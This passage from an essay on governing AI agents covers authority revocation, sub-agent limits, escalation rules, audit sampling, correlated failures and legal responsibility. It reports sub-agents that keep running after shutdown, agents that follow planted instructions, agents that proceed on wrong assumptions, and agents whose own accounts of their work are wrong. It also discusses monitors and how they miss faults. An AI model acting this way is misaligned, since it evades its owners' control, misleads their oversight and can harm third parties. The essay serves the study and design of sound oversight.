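The protocol also has to let work continue if someone else has authorised it. If the purchasing and sales departments share an agent, revoking purchasing's authority should not stop the agent working for sales. But the agent must not use the authority it still has from sales to finish purchasing's old jobs.

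Current software often falls well short of this. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the pause, cancel and time-out functions in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably stop actions already under way, and that an external gate fixed the problem in tests.

Short-lived authority limits the damage when a revocation arrives late. Blycha and colleagues note that a trading partner who has not heard about the revocation will stop accepting the agent's credentials when they expire. If the credentials last an hour, the partner can rely on them for at most an hour after the revocation.

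### What sub-agents may do

A British pharmacist who supplies a medicine under a patient group direction cannot pass that authority to an assistant, but AI agents routinely create sub-agents to do part of a job. Blycha and colleagues explain that the general rule against sub-delegation protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on. The rule does not cover AI agents, but Blycha and colleagues suggest its purpose may matter even more for them, because an agent can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them.

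A principal loses little by delegating to a sub-agent that runs the same model with the same information, but sub-agents often run a cheaper model with a shorter brief. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested strong models that read material through a weaker sub-agent. The sub-agent's summary often left out a warning that the strong model would have noticed if it had read the material itself. The effect disappeared when the sub-agent ran the same strong model, so the cause was the weaker model and not delegation.

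Software can ban agents from delegating their authority, but a total ban would give up much of the speed that makes agents useful. Several designs limit delegation instead. In *Mandato* (2026), a signed mandate states whether an agent may issue sub-mandates, how many levels down they may go, and how much narrower each must be. A sub-mandate cannot remove a requirement that a person confirm a payment.

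*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) adds that the owner should set the ceiling, whereas many existing systems let the delegating agent set it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) warns that a record of who delegated to whom is not enough. A perfect record might show only that one agent after another received the full $5,000 permission.

Narrowing each permission does not limit the total either. An agent with a $5,000 budget could create 100 sub-agents and let each spend $500, for a total of $50,000. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose limits for the whole group in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a plan for attaching legal instruments to AI agents. The instruments would state whether an agent may create others, how many and for what purpose. An agent could not approve a request from a sub-agent it had created.

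Sub-agents can also keep running unseen after someone shuts down the agent that created them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Under AULA, revoking that agent's authority would cancel all the credentials derived from it.

### Obedience along a chain of agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns about chains in which each agent simply does what the previous one asked. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations to describe the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking critically about them. This range is wide for current AI systems because a model usually complies unless the request breaks a safety rule, so in a long chain each agent can become "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

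Suppose a manager asks one agent to reduce trouble with late deliveries. That agent tells a second to end contracts with unreliable suppliers, and the second tells a third to send notice to a packaging firm. The third agent receives a short, lawful task and can't tell from it that the firm is the company's last supplier of boxes.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to notice when a technically allowed request is unclear enough in context to question. This is sensible, but the agent at the end of the chain often has the least context. Needless questions also add up. If ten agents in a chain each question 5 per cent of sound requests, about 40 per cent of sound jobs will be interrupted at least once.

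Concentrating the checks just before irreversible actions would take less work. The last agent could receive the manager's original instruction and compare its task with it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends checking authority afresh at every privileged action instead of trusting whatever the previous agent passed on.

Most of these designs have little evidence behind them so far.

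| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AgentBound (Kaul and colleagues) | A planned benchmark but no results. The system does not prevent planted instructions from misleading an agent. |
| Revocation protocol (Zhu and Wang) | Mathematical proofs and 17 small tests, all with the expected result, but without real outside services |
| Permission system (Ibrahim and Li) | Mathematical proofs and speed tests on artificial data |
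| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | Proposal only, with a simulation planned |
| *Agent Authenticator* | Proposal only |

### When a question is worth its cost

An instruction to "ask when in doubt" is too vague for a program, but a simple rule can replace it. The agent should ask when the chance that the principal would object, multiplied by the loss if they did, is greater than the burden of asking.

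Suppose an agent is about to renew a $5,000 software licence. There is a 2 per cent chance that the manager would object, perhaps because the team is about to change software, and the company would then lose the whole $5,000. The expected loss from renewing without asking is therefore $100. Interrupting the manager costs $20, so the agent should ask. It should act alone only if the chance of an objection is below 0.4 per cent, because the expected loss is then less than $20.

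*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a threshold of this kind minimises the expected loss if the agent's estimates are accurate, and that a consistent bias in either direction increases it.

An overconfident agent might put the chance of an objection at 0.3 per cent, calculate an expected loss of $15, and renew the licence without asking. It would be applying the rule correctly to a wrong estimate. Over 100 such decisions, asking every time would cost $2,000, while acting alone would lead to two objections on average and cost $10,000.

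Overestimating the risk is expensive too. If the true chance of a loss is 0.1 per cent and the agent estimates 2 per cent, it will spend $2,000 on 100 questions to avoid an expected loss of $500. The manager may then stop reading the questions.

The rule also depends on the person giving the right answer. In the August test of Claude Code, only 13.6 per cent of developers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the manager caught bad renewals at that rate, each question would save only $13.60 on average, less than it cost. The company would then need a better check than the manager, because letting the agent act alone would still leave the expected loss at $100.

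### How well agents know when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 (66 per cent) combinations of model and test condition.

An owner who checks only an agent's average accuracy estimate could wrongly conclude that the agent is well calibrated. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80 per cent, close to the true 78 per cent, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

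Explaining the penalties helped some models much more than others. The testers told the models that the penalty for a wrong act was four times the penalty for asking, so they should have asked whenever they were less than 75 per cent sure. This raised the share of correct choices by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, only from 62 to 64 per cent. When it could also reason at length first, it reached 79 per cent. GPT-5-mini reached 87 per cent with both the explanation and the extra reasoning.

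After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B scored close to perfect when testers gave it an accuracy figure to use in the calculation, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but an agent at work must also estimate the chance of being wrong.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents noticed when necessary information was missing. Leading agents completed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the necessary information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Most went ahead on wrong assumptions and produced plausible work. Training made one smaller model better at both asking and finishing tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of work. Companies have released much stronger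 models since these tests, so owners should test the agent they plan to use.

Some triggers avoid the problem because they do not depend on the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent asks before acting when its chance of success looks too low, the act is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. With a limit of $1,000, the agent would have to ask about the $5,000 licence no matter how sure it was. But a fixed trigger, like Commander Benson's reporting distance, can produce too many requests.

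Blycha and colleagues suggest setting a maximum rate of requests and reducing the agent's authority when it exceeds that rate. This is a good way to handle a flood of questions, because otherwise a tired person usually approves everything, which in effect gives the agent more authority when it is least sure.

### Checking 500 acts a day

An American doctor can examine a patient and sign for one treatment that a nurse has given, but an AI agent may perform 500 acts a day. If each act takes two minutes to review, the owner needs 16 hours and 40 minutes to check one day's work.

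Sampling is more realistic. In 20 working days the agent performs 10,000 acts. Reviewing 15 a day, chosen at random, takes the owner half an hour a day and covers 300 of them. If 1 per cent of the acts are faulty, the chance that all 300 are sound is about 0.99^300, or 5 per cent, so the owner has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. The sample will contain only about three of the 100 faulty acts, but that is enough to show that something is wrong.

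Now suppose that only one of the 10,000 acts is a disaster. The sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. The owner would have to review 9,500 acts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Random checks measure common faults well but often miss rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail an audit. It recommends choosing some work at random, to track trends, and some for its importance, novelty or warning signs.

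*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a method that uses confidence scores to review as few decisions as possible while keeping the results reliable. The method counts all errors equally, but most owners care far more about a deleted database than a misspelt email, so they should also choose actions for review by how much harm a mistake could do.

Software can check every act. The automated audit in *LatentRiskBench* (2026) cost about $0.0028 per act and typically took 0.43 seconds. At those rates, checking 500 acts would cost $1.40 and take less than four minutes. In one example, an agent sent a promotional email to an outside marketing platform. The act looked routine, but the audit found that the draft contained internal prices. A tired person reading "campaign sync" in a log would probably have missed this.

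The same study suggests checking actions with outside effects before they happen, and checking low-risk internal actions later or by sampling. Its audit covered records of finished work, so the study did not show how well an agent works when an audit can block its actions.

After-the-fact authentication can carry over to AI agents in a reduced form. Software checks every act, while the owner accepts or rejects the few with serious consequences and reads a random sample of the rest.

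### The same mistake in every copy

A nurse who misunderstands an order puts their own patients at risk, but if a hospital chain uses copies of one AI model, the copies may all make the same mistake on the same day. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". One unusual case can make all the agents fail together, and their agreement then looks like evidence that they are right.

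*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that ten agents from different model families would match about 2.2. Buying from several companies therefore helps, but less than adding the same number of independent forecasters would. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

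Independence matters when one AI system checks another. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous acts. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same act only one time in 1,000. If they are copies that always miss the same acts, they will still miss one in ten. A spending limit in ordinary code may add more protection than a fourth copy, because it fails for different reasons.

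People share blind spots too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A later repeat with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failure. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same computer. Still, thousands of AI agents can have identical training and memories, which is rare among a hospital's nurses.

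Copies of an agent also share a weakness to instructions planted by outsiders, so a trick that works on one may work on them all. A nurse who found a note in a patient's bag with "double the dose" written on it would ignore it or ask who wrote it, but an agent might follow it. Ibrahim and Li's fixed permissions, like AP2's payment checks, limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

### What software allows that people do not

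An owner can also test an AI agent more thoroughly than any human delegate, by running it through the same awkward case hundreds of times before trusting it with real work. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) shows why the number of runs matters. On one task, an agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, it would pass a single test seven times out of eight, and eight tests in a row about a third of the time.

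Eight clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 37 per cent. A tester needs about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and even those runs cover only the situations the tester thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing long tasks is expensive.

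An owner can also keep a complete log of an agent's commands and messages. The prosecution of Soldier F had to rely on conflicting statements from decades earlier, while a good log would show what an agent did and in what order. Separate software should record the log, because agents' own accounts can be wrong, as SaaStr found.

Finally, an owner can correct or suspend every copy of an AI agent at once. The Navy had no such option with its officers after the Fitzgerald collision. This also creates a new risk, because hospitals that depend on the same model would all lose it at the same time if its developer had to suspend it.

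On balance, these advantages make AI agents easier to govern than people for narrow, repetitive, thoroughly tested work. They help much less when a new situation requires judgement. Owners also have to set up the tests, logs and controls, whereas copies of an agent share errors by default.

### Refusal, punishment and named owners

A soldier who obeys a plainly criminal order can go to prison. Developers train AI models to refuse such orders, but an AI agent owes nobody a legal duty. Tomašev and colleagues warn that models' tendency to please users and follow instructions can make them less likely to challenge a request. The duty therefore has to fall on the companies that build and deploy agents. They should be held responsible when an agent carries out an order that a reasonable developer would have built it to refuse, and separate software should block the most serious acts if the model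 does not refuse.

Punishing an AI agent achieves little because it does not understand the penalty or learn from it, which *No One to Blame* (2026) calls "sanction incapacity". The study also warns that people who treat software like a person may blame it instead of those responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that a penalty has no good target, since penalising a whole model affects countless copies that did nothing wrong, and penalising one agent's identity code accomplishes little if its user can create another.

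Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that penalties could influence goal-pursuing AI agents, whether or not the agents feel anything, by making their goals harder to reach. This would require a stable agent to penalise. In their opening example, a home assistant creates 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and consults other companies' agents. When the FBI investigates unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, some of those agents no longer exist.

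One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold its own money and computing power, which a court could seize. The agents in charge would then have a reason to obey the law and to exclude agents with different goals.

The proposal would help trace acts to human owners, because each A-corp would have to identify its owners. Its case for deterrence is weaker, because it rests on the predictions that agents will protect their company's resources and that badly run A-corps will go out of business. A badly run A-corp could do serious harm before it closed, and one with few assets would have little to lose.

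Taking away a nurse's licence punishes the nurse and protects future patients. Only the protection carries over to AI. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic and stop the AI system from renewing prescriptions, but the financial loss that might deter carelessness falls on the company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests a similar division of legal duties. Developers could be required to build agents that follow the law, deployers could be strictly liable if their agents break it, and users could be required to avoid illegal agents.

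The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends named owners for each agent's role, authority, risks, supervision and later changes. It also recommends a written authorisation with scheduled reviews. The packaging company could have gone further and suspended the agent when the purchasing manager changed jobs, until a successor had read the instruction and signed for it.

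If an agent has several owners, each may assume that another is watching it, so one person should have overall responsibility and the power to pause the agent. That person also needs enough time. Tomašev and colleagues say companies must find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If reviewing each agent's random sample takes half an hour a day, an owner with ten agents would spend five hours a day on samples alone, before handling any questions or serious incidents.
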